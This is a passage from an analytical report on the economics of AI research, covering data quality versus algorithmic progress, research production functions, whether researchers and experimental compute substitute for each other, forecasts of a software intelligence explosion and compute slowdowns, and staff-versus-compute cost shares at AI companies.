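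Scoring text takes compute. Beam's English and technical web pages came to 111 trillion tokens before deduplication. A language model with 7 billion parameters uses about 14 billion FLOP per token, so scoring all this text with one would take about 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly half of Beam's pretraining compute. Reflection instead had a strong model label several hundred thousand documents and trained a small classifier on the labels. A company with more compute can score more of its text with better models.

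Larger runs also need looser filters. Reflection divided its English web text into twenty equal tiers by quality. Its smallest models did best when trained on the top three tiers, and its largest test models did best on the top six. For the main run, which was much longer than any of the tests, the team kept nine. The top three tiers held about 2.2 trillion tokens, so the model would have had to see each token nearly four times to fill its 8.3 trillion tokens of English web text.

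Repeating good text helps up to a point. The Olmo 3 researchers found that repeating the top 5% of web text and including less of the rest worked better than using the top quarter once, but they allowed at most seven copies. In experiments reported in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026), the top 1% of the text came to only 26 million tokens, and loosening the filter consistently worked better than repeating that small slice. With five or ten times as much text at each level of quality, the choice of filter made little difference.

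A small test can hide this problem. Suppose a strict filter leaves 1 trillion tokens and the main run needs 10 trillion. A test that uses 100 billion tokens repeats none of them, so the strict filter may come out best in the test but do badly in the main run. Reflection solved this by shrinking the data supply in proportion to the test. In this example, the test model would see only 10 billion different tokens, ten times each.

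The benefit of specialised data may also shrink in larger models. *HLAT* (2024) describes a 70-billion-parameter model that improved by 10% in mathematics and 5% in coding after its developers increased the share of mathematics and code in the last 400 billion training tokens. The same paper cites Meta's finding that a similar step greatly helped the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 but did little for the 405-billion-parameter version.

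### Millidge's argument

*Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Beren Millidge, 2025) argues that forecasters credit algorithms with gains that came from data. Millidge's main example is Qwen3, a 2025 model family from Alibaba. It has almost the same architecture and training setup as Meta's Llama 2 from 2023 but performs far better. In his view, methods changed little between 2022 and 2024. He accepts that midtraining and reinforcement learning with automatic checks were important advances, but both depend heavily on having the right data.

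He thinks part of the improvement comes from data that resembles the tests. Qwen3 was trained on huge numbers of synthetic maths, coding and multiple-choice questions. Llama 2 would probably do better on questions about obscure forum posts from 2008, but nobody measures that. If he is right, the size of the gain depends on what the evaluation includes.

Millidge wrote from experience and offered no detailed evidence, but he proposed an experiment that would train old and new recipes on old and new data with the same compute. In September 2026, *Pretraining progress is mostly data* reported a version of this experiment. Patel and Han combined seven public training recipes, from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, with seven public datasets from the same years, and scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. With 10^19 FLOP, data contributed a factor of 12.0 to progress between 2019 and 2025, and recipes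 contributed a factor of 3.7.

Those two factors multiply to 44, but the newest recipe and newest data together gained only 1.57× a year, or about 15× over the six years, so the gains must overlap. If both factors are measured from the 2019 starting point, counting data first leaves only 1.25× for recipes, while counting recipes first leaves 4× for data. Depending on the order, data accounts for between 52% and 92% of the total on a logarithmic scale. Millidge wins his bet in either case, at least for small models and these benchmarks.

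The results depend heavily on the choice of benchmarks. Training on The Pile, a dataset with many scientific papers, patents and legal opinions, gave much worse results than training on the older OpenWebText, probably because such documents help little with quiz questions in everyday English. Patel and Han also warn that small models can learn less of what is in their data, so better data may matter less at the frontier. Many changes to the training recipe since 2019 were meant to keep very large runs stable or fit them into memory, which doesn't help a run of 10^19 FLOP.

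Gundlach and colleagues used an estimate of at most 3× for better datasets. It comes from DataComp-LM, where most of the older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another at 10^20 to 10^22 FLOP. DataComp-LM also claims a tenfold gain for its own new dataset. The 3× is therefore a reasonable estimate of how much the older datasets differed, but a poor upper limit on what curation can achieve. Gundlach and colleagues call it highly uncertain and accept that newer datasets could matter more.

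They were also trying to explain a different kind of progress, the reduction in text prediction error since 2012. Data that makes a model better at answering exam questions may barely affect that measure. Even a large gain from data would account for a minority of the total progress over that longer period. Multiplying their reconstructed 3,360× by a 12× gain from data would make data responsible for 23% of progress on a logarithmic scale, and a 3× gain would make it 12%. Millidge's claim is much more plausible for recent years, after the basic architecture had settled.

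Anson Ho of Epoch AI thinks that both data quality and scale-dependent algorithms were important, and isn't sure that either fully explains the measured pace of progress. In his February 2026 essay, he finds Millidge's case strongest for synthetic data and distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's output. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train the teacher. Ho notes that some estimates try to exclude distilled models and still find rapid progress. But capabilities had improved in the year before the essay without much growth in training compute, and better data explains that more easily than algorithms that need larger runs do.

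Some of this dispute is about labels. For example, a better method of generating training problems could count as an improvement in either algorithms or data. For the question of talent, the label matters less than who makes the improvement and what they need to test it.

### How long the gains can last

The gains from filtering seem to be limited. Most of the datasets that Patel and Han compared are drawn from the same source, Common Crawl. Once a developer has removed the spam and duplicates, stricter filters start to remove text that a large model could use. The web also grows far more slowly than training compute. Synthetic text could extend the supply, but Patel and Han did not test how far.

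The supply of tasks for reinforcement learning has no such fixed limit, because developers can keep commissioning harder ones as models improve. Millidge describes exact copies of websites such as Airbnb and Amazon in which agents practise, along with recordings of people using them. He compares this approach to the expert systems of earlier decades, for which specialists wrote down their knowledge as rules. He argues that progress will be slow and expensive if every new skill needs its own collection of tasks, and he now expects advanced AI somewhat later than he did before.

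Ho raises the opposite possibility, that automated researchers could greatly speed up progress just by building better environments. This might require less growth in training compute than scale-dependent algorithms do. AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt similarly argues that many past improvements to pretraining datasets are the kind that automated researchers could find by trying different data and measuring the result. Both possibilities depend on how well models apply what they learn from one set of tasks to others, and on how much compute the tests take.

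Spending on expert-made data is large but poorly documented. Millidge estimated that Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply training data, each had revenue of about $1 billion in 2025, mostly from large AI developers. He guessed that such spending was growing three- or fourfold a year, about as fast as spending on compute but from a much lower base. Ho says that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data, including reinforcement learning environments.

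Much of this money pays skilled workers, including doctors and people with PhDs, to write questions, model answers and explanations of their reasoning. They work for suppliers, so an AI developer's headcount and payroll understate how much human expertise goes into its models. Cunningham and colleagues list the share of research and development spending that goes to data among the biggest unknowns in the field. Without that figure, outsiders cannot compare a developer's gain from spending another dollar on expert-written tasks with its gain from spending it on chips.

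## How researchers and experimental compute combine in research

A company that wants better algorithms can hire more researchers or give its current ones more chips for experiments. Economists would describe this choice with a production function, a formula that gives the output for any combination of inputs.

### The research production function

Most forecasters use a formula that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for productivity growth in whole economies. Applied to AI research, it is

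dA/dt = θ × A^(1−β) × F(K, L)^λ

A is algorithmic efficiency, and dA/dt is the speed at which it rises. K is experimental compute, L is research labour, and F(K, L) combines the two into a single quantity called research effort. θ is a constant. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

growth rate of A = θ × F(K, L)^λ / A^β

The exponent β measures diminishing returns. Researchers tend to make the easiest improvements first, such as removing duplicated text from the training data, so the same effort achieves less as A rises. If β is 1, each doubling of A halves the growth rate that a given effort produces.

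The exponent λ measures the penalty for working in parallel. Teams that work at the same time partly repeat one another's work. If λ is 0.7, doubling research effort makes progress 1.6 times as fast, and ten times the effort makes it five times as fast.

Over the long run, the ratio λ/β determines how fast A grows as a company's research effort grows. If effort doubles every year, A also doubles every year when the ratio is 1, and quadruples every year when it is 2. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* lists published estimates of 0.83 for computer chess, 1.26 for computer vision and 1.89 (range 1.07 to 3.21) for language models. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, warn that such functions are difficult to estimate, which can make the results highly uncertain or unreliable.

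Estimates of the returns to research effort (λ/β) depend on what counts as effort, which is hard to decide. Suppose that in one year algorithmic efficiency triples, the number of researchers doubles and experimental compute quadruples. Counting only researchers gives a λ/β of 1.6. Giving researchers and compute equal weight lowers it to about 1.06, because effort measured this way grew faster. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* acknowledges that if experiments also matter, a model with labour as the only input will overstate how far AI could speed up its own development.

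A constant λ also overstates how fast very large teams can work, because it implies that enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of a robot factory, which no number of engineers with today's tools could make twice as productive within ten minutes. Some steps have to wait for the results of earlier ones. An improvement that needs six successive two-week rounds of experiments takes twelve weeks, however many people work on it.

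Trammell therefore adds a ceiling, set by how much work a company's present tools can divide up, coordinate and put back together. Better tools raise the ceiling, but researchers have to invent them first. In the formula, λ falls as the team grows. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland roughly guess an exponent of 0.7 for growth from 800 to 4,000 employees and 0.3 for growth from 4,000 to 200,000. At these values, the fivefold increase in staff and the fiftyfold increase that follows each speed up research about threefold.

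### What the elasticity of substitution changes

The usual choice for F is the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function:

F = [γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, and γ is the weight on compute. At σ = 1 the formula is undefined, and F becomes the Cobb–Douglas function, K^γ × L^(1−γ).

Suppose the weights are equal and both inputs start at 1, so that F is also 1. The company then hires ten times as many researchers and buys no more chips. If σ is 0.5, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is −1, and research effort is

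F = 1 / (0.5/1 + 0.5/10) = 1 / 0.55 = 1.82

Even an infinite number of researchers could only remove the second term, so effort cannot exceed 2. The table gives results for other changes in the number of researchers.

| σ | A tenth as many | Twice as many | Ten times as many | 100 times as many | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 1.33 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.32 | 1.41 | 3.16 | 10 | none |
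| 2 | 0.43 | 1.46 | 4.33 | 30 | none |

The tenfold hiring also changes which input raises effort more when it grows further. Before the hiring, 1% more of either input raises effort by 0.5%. Afterwards, if σ is 0.5, 1% more compute raises effort by 0.91%, while 1% more researchers raises it by only 0.09%. If σ is 2, researchers have the larger effect, at 0.76% against 0.24% for compute.

When σ is low, the bottleneck is whichever input has grown less. That can be either staff or compute, because the two play the same role in the formula. Compute has grown much faster than staff over the past decade, so if raw computing power and staff were strong complements, staff would probably be the bottleneck by now.

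The ceiling also depends on the weights. If compute has two-thirds of the weight instead of half, the ceiling at σ = 0.5 falls from 2 to 1.5. This ceiling is on effort, and progress rises by less than effort when λ is below 1.

### Estimating σ from what companies buy

Whitfill and Wu tried to infer σ from the decisions of AI companies. When chips become cheaper relative to staff, a company that minimises its costs will use more compute per researcher, and the size of the change depends on σ:

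ln(K/L) = σ × ln(w/r) + constant

where w is the cost of an employee and r is the price of a unit of compute. If compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to staff, compute per researcher should rise about threefold at σ = 0.5, tenfold at σ = 1 and a hundredfold at σ = 2. At σ = 1 the division of spending between the two stays the same. Below 1, the share spent on compute falls as compute gets cheaper, and above 1 it rises.

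Whitfill and Wu have data on OpenAI from 2016 to 2024, Google's DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, Anthropic from 2022 to 2024, and DeepSeek in 2023 and 2024. They report 27 observations, each for one company in one year, although those ranges add up to only 25. Headcounts come from the data provider PitchBook and include staff who do no research. Wages come from financial statements for DeepMind and for OpenAI's early years, and otherwise from job adverts, salary websites and news reports. For r, they used the cost of renting the chips each company was probably using.

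They estimated σ in two ways. In the raw-compute version, K is simply the amount of experimental compute. The estimate is 2.58, so compute and labour are strong substitutes. In the experiments version, K is replaced by the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, which is proportional to

experimental compute / training compute

The reasoning is that researchers need larger tests as the main training run grows. The estimate of σ then falls to −0.10. A negative σ makes no sense in this model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that researchers and experiments work only in fixed proportions.

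Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis with different samples and methods. The brackets give the standard errors.

| Sample or method | Raw compute | Near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
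| Local wages used to isolate changes in labour costs | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

They describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout, but this overstates how robust the raw-compute estimate is. With adjusted compute prices, it drops just below 1, where the inputs are no longer substitutes. With data from 2020 onwards, it is too uncertain to distinguish from 1. Allowing for guesswork in the data roughly doubles the standard errors of the main estimates, to 0.66 and 0.42.

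### Why the two versions disagree

The same purchases can look like evidence that researchers and experimental compute are substitutes or that they are complements, depending on what we think the company is buying. Suppose that over a few years the price of compute halves, wages and staff numbers stay the same, and the main training run becomes ten times larger. If the company runs the same number of experiments, each still using 1% of the main run's compute, it needs ten times as much experimental compute.

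In the raw-compute version, the price of compute has halved and the amount used per researcher has risen tenfold, so σ is ln(10)/ln(2), or about 3.3. In the experiments version, each experiment uses ten times the compute at half the price, so it costs five times as much. The company still runs the same number of experiments per researcher, which means it hasn't replaced any experiments with people, so σ is 0.

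The choice between the versions depends on whether researchers need bigger experiments as models grow, or whether companies ran bigger ones just because they could afford to. Data on prices and quantities alone cannot settle this. Gundlach and colleagues found improvements that depend on scale, which is a reason to think researchers do need bigger experiments, at least for changes to the network's design.

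Whitfill and Wu offer a statistical argument for the experiments version. They argue that if the raw-compute version were right, adding training compute to the regression should not change the estimate, yet the estimate changes a great deal. But this test is weak because of how they measured experimental compute.

### The assumed ratio of research to training compute

Nobody outside the companies knows how much experimental compute they used each year. The technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024. Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to every company in every year, and they call the resulting estimates the coarsest of their variables.

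With a constant ratio, the number of near-frontier experiments is the same at DeepMind in 2014 as at OpenAI in 2024. The experiments version is supposed to show how companies trade experiments against people, but the data contain no variation in experiments at all. Written out, the regression equation becomes

ln(T/3) − ln(L) = constant + σ × ln(w/r) + (1−σ) × ln(T)

where T is training compute. T appears on both sides. In the regression, including it on the left therefore has no effect on the estimate of σ, which depends only on how headcount moves with relative prices once training compute is held fixed. It also helps explain why the experiments version appears to fit so well, accounting for 98% of the variation. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this version could be badly wrong if the ratio has changed a lot.

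There is some reason to doubt the one-to-three ratio of research to training compute that Whitfill and Wu used. The estimate for OpenAI that Cunningham and colleagues cite implies that other research used nine times as much compute as final training runs in 2024, though the sources may draw the line between research and training differently. An error in the ratio would not matter if it were the same every year, because the constant would absorb it, but a trend in the ratio would matter. In the example above, if the company had halved its experiments per researcher as experiments became five times as expensive, σ in the experiments version would be 0.43 instead of 0.

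The raw-compute version has a related weakness. Since experimental compute is always a third of training compute, this version measures how training compute per employee grew as chips got cheaper. Companies also had other reasons to enlarge their training runs, mainly that they had discovered bigger models were better and that investors were willing to pay for them. The regression treats that growth as a response to prices, which would make the estimate of σ too high.

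Both versions also assume that every employee is equally skilled and that companies could buy as much of each input as they wanted. The 27 observations come from four companies, and the inputs mostly rise together over time, so the data contain much less information than the number of observations suggests. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive.

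### Epoch AI's argument from manufacturing

The estimates attracted attention because of a dispute about the software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do AI research and improve their own algorithms faster and faster without more chips. Whitfill and Wu show that the conditions for such an explosion are stricter when σ is lower. If σ is above 1, λ/β has to exceed 1. If σ is 1, λ/β has to exceed 1/(1−γ), which is 2 if researchers and compute have equal weight and 3 if compute has two-thirds of the weight. If σ is below 1, an explosion can happen only if ideas get easier to find as algorithms improve, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

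Most published estimates of λ/β are between 0.8 and 2. At those values, an explosion is possible if compute and labour are substitutes, and unlikely otherwise.

Epoch AI argued in a blog post that it was more natural to assume researchers and compute are complements. It knew of no good estimate for AI research, so it looked at other industries. The economists Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval had estimated the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing at 0.7. With that value, Epoch AI wrote, an acceleration driven by software alone would die out before efficiency had improved tenfold.

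Other forecasters have borrowed numbers in the same way. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses a σ of 0.61 from an economic model by Epoch AI, with a range from 0 to 0.83. That σ describes how well automated research tasks can substitute for tasks only people can do, so it isn't direct evidence about experiments.

### Davidson's replies

Tom Davidson replied to Epoch AI in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He calculated that, if researchers and compute are weighted equally, the manufacturing estimate implies that AI progress can reach only about six times its present speed, no matter how many superintelligent researchers a company adds. He finds that hard to believe because such researchers could run smaller experiments, design them better, stop the unpromising ones early and optimise every part of the software,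 while a washing-machine factory has few comparable opportunities.

Some of his objections concern the estimates themselves. Studies of manufacturing usually look at cases where the ratio of labour to capital changes by about a factor of two, whereas automated research could change it by many orders of magnitude. The studies mostly measure effects within a year or so, before firms have adapted how they work to the new mix of inputs. Estimates of σ over longer periods tend to be closer to 1. The studies also measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones.

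These are good reasons not to apply the figure of 0.7 to AI research, but weaker reasons for any particular higher figure. Davidson thinks σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1, largely because lower values imply ceilings on research speed that he considers too low. At σ = 0.83, his ceiling is 32 times the present speed, but this calculation gives compute and labour equal weights. If compute has two-thirds of the weight, the ceiling falls to under eight times the present speed, and a ceiling of 30 times would require a σ of about 0.89. An intuition about the highest possible speed therefore determines σ only if the present weight of compute is also known.

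Davidson also argues that the scarce input is experiments rather than compute. When algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can train twice as many models of a given capability with the same chips. Epoch AI's argument assumes that one essential input stays fixed, but on this view both inputs can grow.

A natural objection is that only near-frontier experiments count. Better algorithms do not increase their number, because developers also apply the improvements to the main run to build a more capable model. Davidson replies, as he did in the exchange with Josephson, that near-frontier experiments have become rarer but algorithmic progress has not slowed as a result.

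The production function makes his point more precise. If σ is zero in the experiments version and the ratio of experimental to training compute has not changed since 2014, then research effort cannot have grown since then, however many people the companies hired. With ideas getting harder to find, algorithmic progress should have slowed every year. There is little sign that it has, so at least one of these assumptions is probably wrong.

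A defender of the experiments version could say that researchers have become better at learning from small runs. In Whitfill and Wu's model, x is the number of useful experiments a company can get from the compute of one frontier run. If results from a run a thousandth of the size carry over to the frontier, x is 1,000. They treat x as constant, but it depends partly on skill. Researchers raised it by discovering scaling laws and methods such as μTransfer. So talent may relieve a shortage of experiments even if the two are strict complements at any given moment.

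Davidson gives a 10–40% chance that software alone could raise effective training compute by a factor of 100,000 in under a year. He expects compute bottlenecks to have little effect at first and a large one later. However, the CES formula implies a noticeable effect fairly early. With 1,000 times as much labour, the same amount of compute and equal weights on the two, research is about 32 times as fast at σ = 1 and 10 times as fast at σ = 0.83.

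### A company with much slower researchers

Greenblatt and Lifland approach the question by imagining less labour instead of more. In their thought experiment, a normal AI company has 4,000 employees, a year to work and the use of 10 million H100 chips. A slow company has the same total compute but only 800 employees, none better than the normal company's median, and one week to work. An automated company, also with the same total compute, has 200,000 employees, all as good as the world's best, and the equivalent of 50 years to work.

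Greenblatt expects the slow company to achieve less than a tenth of what the normal one does. The step from the normal company to the automated one is at least as large as the step from the slow company to the normal one. He therefore thinks the automated company should progress at least ten times as fast as the normal one, and his best guess is about twenty times. Anyone who thinks that slower researchers would greatly reduce progress but that faster ones would hardly increase it has to explain why today's researchers happen to work at about the speed where going faster stops helping much.

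A low σ would provide such an explanation. In the table above, with σ at 0.5, losing nine-tenths of the researchers makes effort 5.5 times smaller, while having ten times as many makes it only 1.8 times larger. The gain and the loss match only at σ = 1, so assuming that the two steps are similar is close to assuming that σ is 1, at least if labour and compute are about equally important at present. Greenblatt and Lifland discuss this objection using the example of a wheat farm, where a hundredth of the water would ruin the crop but a hundred times the water would not help much. A company might be in a similar position if it has chosen its staff and chips to suit each other.

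They doubt that the balance explains much, because the compute available for research has grown more than ten-million-fold since AlexNet, an influential image-recognition network of 2012. If labour and compute have equal weights today, σ is 0.5, and research labour has grown a thousandfold since 2012, then doubling the number of researchers in 2012 would have raised research effort by only about 0.005%. Hardly anyone believes that extra researchers would have added so little, so strong complementarity between people and raw compute is difficult to defend.

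The history is much weaker evidence against the version based on the number of near-frontier experiments. Main training runs have grown along with compute, so that number has changed far less than the number of chips.

Part of the slow company's trouble would also come from using methods designed for a different mix of people and chips. An automated company would have the same problem, at least at first, so this problem is not a reason to expect a gain as large as the loss. Greenblatt and Lifland partly allow for such differences. For example, they give the automated company fifty times the staff but cut the slow company's staff only fivefold. Still, their figures of ten and twenty are guesses about companies nobody has observed.

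### Experiments that could measure σ

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill argue that experiments would inform this debate more than further analysis of existing data. They suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring how much each budget changes what they discover. Random assignment would remove the main problem with company data, which is that the firms with the most chips may also have the best people and ideas. They also suggest testing how well improvements found in small runs carry over to large ones, which would show whether near-frontier experiments are needed.

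Cunningham and colleagues propose that companies randomly give some teams more people and others more compute. This would be expensive, so they suggest two cheaper versions. Companies could use AI agents as the labour, or ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

In principle, the three answers are just enough to work out λ, γ and σ. The answer about doubling both inputs gives the penalty for parallel work, and the other two give the weights and the elasticity. But doubling is too small a change to distinguish values of σ in practice. With equal weights and no parallel penalty, twice as many researchers raise effort by a factor of 1.33 if σ is 0.5 and 1.46 if σ is 2. No manager can guess accurately enough to tell these apart, and even a real trial would need a very large number of teams to detect the difference. Tenfold changes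 would be much more informative, since the factors would then be 1.82 and 4.33.

That is a strong reason to use AI agents, because a company can run ten or a hundred times as many of them for a week without hiring anybody. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents a well-defined problem, such as speeding up NanoGPT training, for a fixed period. The fixed period helps separate the penalty for working in parallel from the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Researchers could also see how large a group can get before its agents start to duplicate one another's work, and whether better coordination tools raise that limit.

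Trials lasting a few weeks may still understate σ, making researchers and compute look more complementary than they are in the long run, because companies may need months to reorganise around a new mix of the two. Agents may also make different mistakes from people, so a σ measured with agents may not apply to human teams. Only a few companies have enough compute to test whether small-scale discoveries work at frontier scale.

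### Forecasting a slowdown in compute

The production function can help forecast what happens if compute grows more slowly, even without a good estimate of σ. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives physical reasons to expect slower growth. Data centres that draw more than a gigawatt usually take several years to build, and a major upgrade of a chip factory takes about two years.

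Whitfill and colleagues used METR's time horizon as their measure of progress. In their main model, experimental compute is the only input to algorithmic research. This rules out a software intelligence explosion by assumption. The horizon then grows according to

growth of horizon = 0.454 × (growth of training compute + λ/β × growth of experimental compute)

Compute contributes through larger training runs and through experiments that lead to better algorithms. If training compute and experimental compute both grow half as fast, the horizon also grows half as fast.

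They applied this to OpenAI's projections of its spending on compute, in which growth slows from about 2028. AI systems would complete month-long software tasks with 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because a larger share of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown begins.

The forecast's dates are already outdated because they assume that the horizon doubles about every seven months. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites a later METR estimate of 131 days for the period since 2023. The delay is also sensitive to the shape of the curve. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed each increase in compute to bring smaller gains than the last, the delay for week-long tasks rose from two years to seven.

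They also added human researchers, using a Cobb–Douglas function, so σ is 1. With OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth reduces horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. They gave labour an exponent of 0.67, citing Ho and Whitfill, but that paper's 0.67 was the exponent on compute. With 0.33 for labour, the reduction is about 47%. With either exponent, continued hiring does little to offset slower compute growth.

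This result hardly depends on σ. With the same λ/β of 0.95 and the same growth in staff, the long-run reduction stays between roughly 41% and 50% even if σ is far below or far above 1. Slower growth in training compute directly causes most of the reduction, and the staff is growing too slowly to offset it.

A company could temporarily lessen the slowdown by moving compute from experiments to training. If it uses a tenth of its research and development compute for final runs, as the estimate for OpenAI suggests, it could double its training compute by giving up a ninth of its experimental compute. It could repeat this doubling only a few times before it had too little compute left for experiments.

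The value of σ matters if research labour can grow much faster than human staff. To offset a halving of compute growth in this model, labour would have to grow about eightfold a year if it substituted strongly for raw compute, and about eightyfold if σ were 1. If σ were well below 1, no amount of extra labour would be enough. No company can hire at either rate. Even capacity for running AI agents grew only 4.6-fold in the year Epoch AI measured, although more capable agents would also add to the supply of labour.

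## What spending and pay at AI companies reveal

AI companies decide every year how much to spend on people and how much on chips. Economists can use those decisions to estimate how much each input contributes to research, without knowing σ, the elasticity of substitution. But the method depends on accurate accounts, which are rare, and on companies having spent their money well.

### The cost-share argument

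A company that minimises its costs gets the same amount of extra research, m, from the last dollar it spends on either input. Suppose it buys L units of research labour at a price of w each and K units of compute at a price of r each. Hiring 1% more labour costs 1% of the wage bill, so it adds m × wL/100 to research output. If doubling both inputs would double output, total output is m × (wL + rK). Dividing the gain by the total gives

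percentage gain from 1% more labour = wL / (wL + rK)

The right-hand side is labour's share of research spending.

Whitfill cites a report in The Information that OpenAI spent $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute in 2024. Labour's share of that total is 41%. On these figures, 1% more staff would have cost $7 million and raised research output by 0.41%, while 1% more compute would have cost $10 million and raised it by 0.59%. With a parallel-work penalty of λ = 0.7, the gains shrink to 0.29% and 0.41%.

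The calculation assumes that an extra dollar is equally productive on either input, so it shows only the effect of a percentage change in an input. Forecasters need to know that effect when chip growth slows or research labour becomes abundant. But the calculation applies only to small changes, because each input's share of spending shifts as one input outgrows the other.

### How OpenAI divided its compute in 2024

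The $1 billion for research compute is probably much too low. In *Most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments* (2025), Epoch AI points out that OpenAI had spread this cost over "multiple years" in its accounts. Epoch AI assumed two years, which puts 2024 spending on research compute at about $2 billion. OpenAI also spent $3 billion on what it called training compute and $1.8 billion on inference. Nobody outside the company knows where it drew the line between research and training, so Epoch AI combined the two into $5 billion of research and development (R&D) compute.

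Epoch AI then estimated what the final training runs of OpenAI's released models had cost. The most expensive was GPT-4.5. Epoch AI put its cluster at 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips, its training time at 90 to 165 days, and the rental price at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The middle of those ranges gives a cost of roughly $400 million. Adding the smaller models brings the total to about $500 million, a tenth of the $5 billion spent on R&D compute. Even if all three figures for GPT-4.5 were at the top of their ranges, its run would have cost $1.2 billion, less than a quarter of R&D compute spending.

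OpenAI spent the remaining $4.5 billion on experiments, synthetic data and models that it never released. The spending totals come from documents that OpenAI showed to investors in September 2024, so they include projections for the last quarter. Epoch AI considers them roughly right, partly because they are consistent with OpenAI's revenue and its widely reported losses.

Labour's share of the cost falls from 41% to 26% if research compute was $2 billion, and to 13% if it was the whole $4.5 billion. The $4.5 billion seems the better figure for algorithmic research, since a failed large run is an experiment even if accountants classify it differently.

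A forecaster who puts labour's share at 41% instead of 13% will expect far more from extra researchers. If σ is 1, ten times as much research labour multiplies research effort by 2.6 at the 41% share, but only by 1.4 at 13%. Tom Davidson's ceiling on research speed is even more sensitive to this share. His ceiling is 32-fold, assuming a σ of 0.83 and equal weights, but it falls to about 14-fold if labour's share is 41% and about twofold if it is 13%.

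### Evidence from company filings

OpenAI might have been unusual, so Denain and Wu (2026) repeated the exercise for two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. Both companies had disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Final training runs made up 22.6% of that spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI.

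MiniMax's percentage is uncertain because much of it comes from a video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share would be about 12%. The percentages also measure spending rather than computation. Chips tend to sit idle more often during experiments than during final runs, because jobs fail or wait for someone to fix a bug, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the FLOP than of the spending.

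The filings also include staff costs, which can be compared directly with compute spending. According to Epoch AI, MiniMax spent $48 million on staff and $142 million on R&D compute in the first nine months of 2025, and Z.ai spent $72 million on staff and $183 million on R&D compute in the first half of the year. For Anthropic, Epoch AI relied on reports in The Information, which do not separate staff from other costs.

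Anthropic's filings for its stock market listing are more recent. Sacra, an investor research company, puts Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense for the third quarter of 2026 at $9.86 billion, which includes the cost of serving customers. R&D took about 60% of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025. If that share still held, R&D compute cost about $5.9 billion in the quarter. *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026) reports the staff costs.

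| Company and period | Staff | Research compute | Labour's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024, as first reported | $700 million | $1 billion | 41% |
| OpenAI, 2024, research compute adjusted for amortisation | $700 million | $2 billion | 26% |
| OpenAI, 2024, all R&D compute except final runs | $700 million | $4.5 billion | 13% |
| MiniMax, January–September 2025 | $48 million | $142 million | 25% |
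| Z.ai, January–June 2025 | $72 million | $183 million | 28% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | under $2.9 billion | $4.1 billion | under 41% |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $1.7 billion | $5.9 billion (assumed) | 22% |

Apart from the first estimate for OpenAI and the loose upper limit for Anthropic in 2025, labour's share is between 13% and 28%. The figures for MiniMax, Z.ai and Anthropic include final training runs. Excluding those runs would raise MiniMax's and Z.ai's shares to about 30%. But the staff costs also include salespeople, lawyers and other staff who do no research. If only half of Anthropic's pay went to R&D staff, its labour share would be 13%.

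The companies also differ in the share of their compute spending that goes to R&D. In 2025, that share was 95% at Z.ai and 79% at MiniMax, which had few customers to serve. OpenAI's share was about 74% in 2024. For 2025, Epoch AI cites a projection of $9 billion for OpenAI's R&D compute. It also reports that OpenAI committed to about $50 billion of compute for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. That implies a 2025 budget of about $17 billion, of which R&D would have taken about half. The trend may have reversed by August 2026. Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, discussed a shift of compute from inference back to R&D in *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* (Patel, 2026).

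### Where the accounts mislead

Reported salaries leave out the experts who work for data suppliers and may also exclude stock, which can be worth more than the salary. If OpenAI's staff received another $700 million in stock in 2024, labour's share of spending would rise from 13% to 24%.

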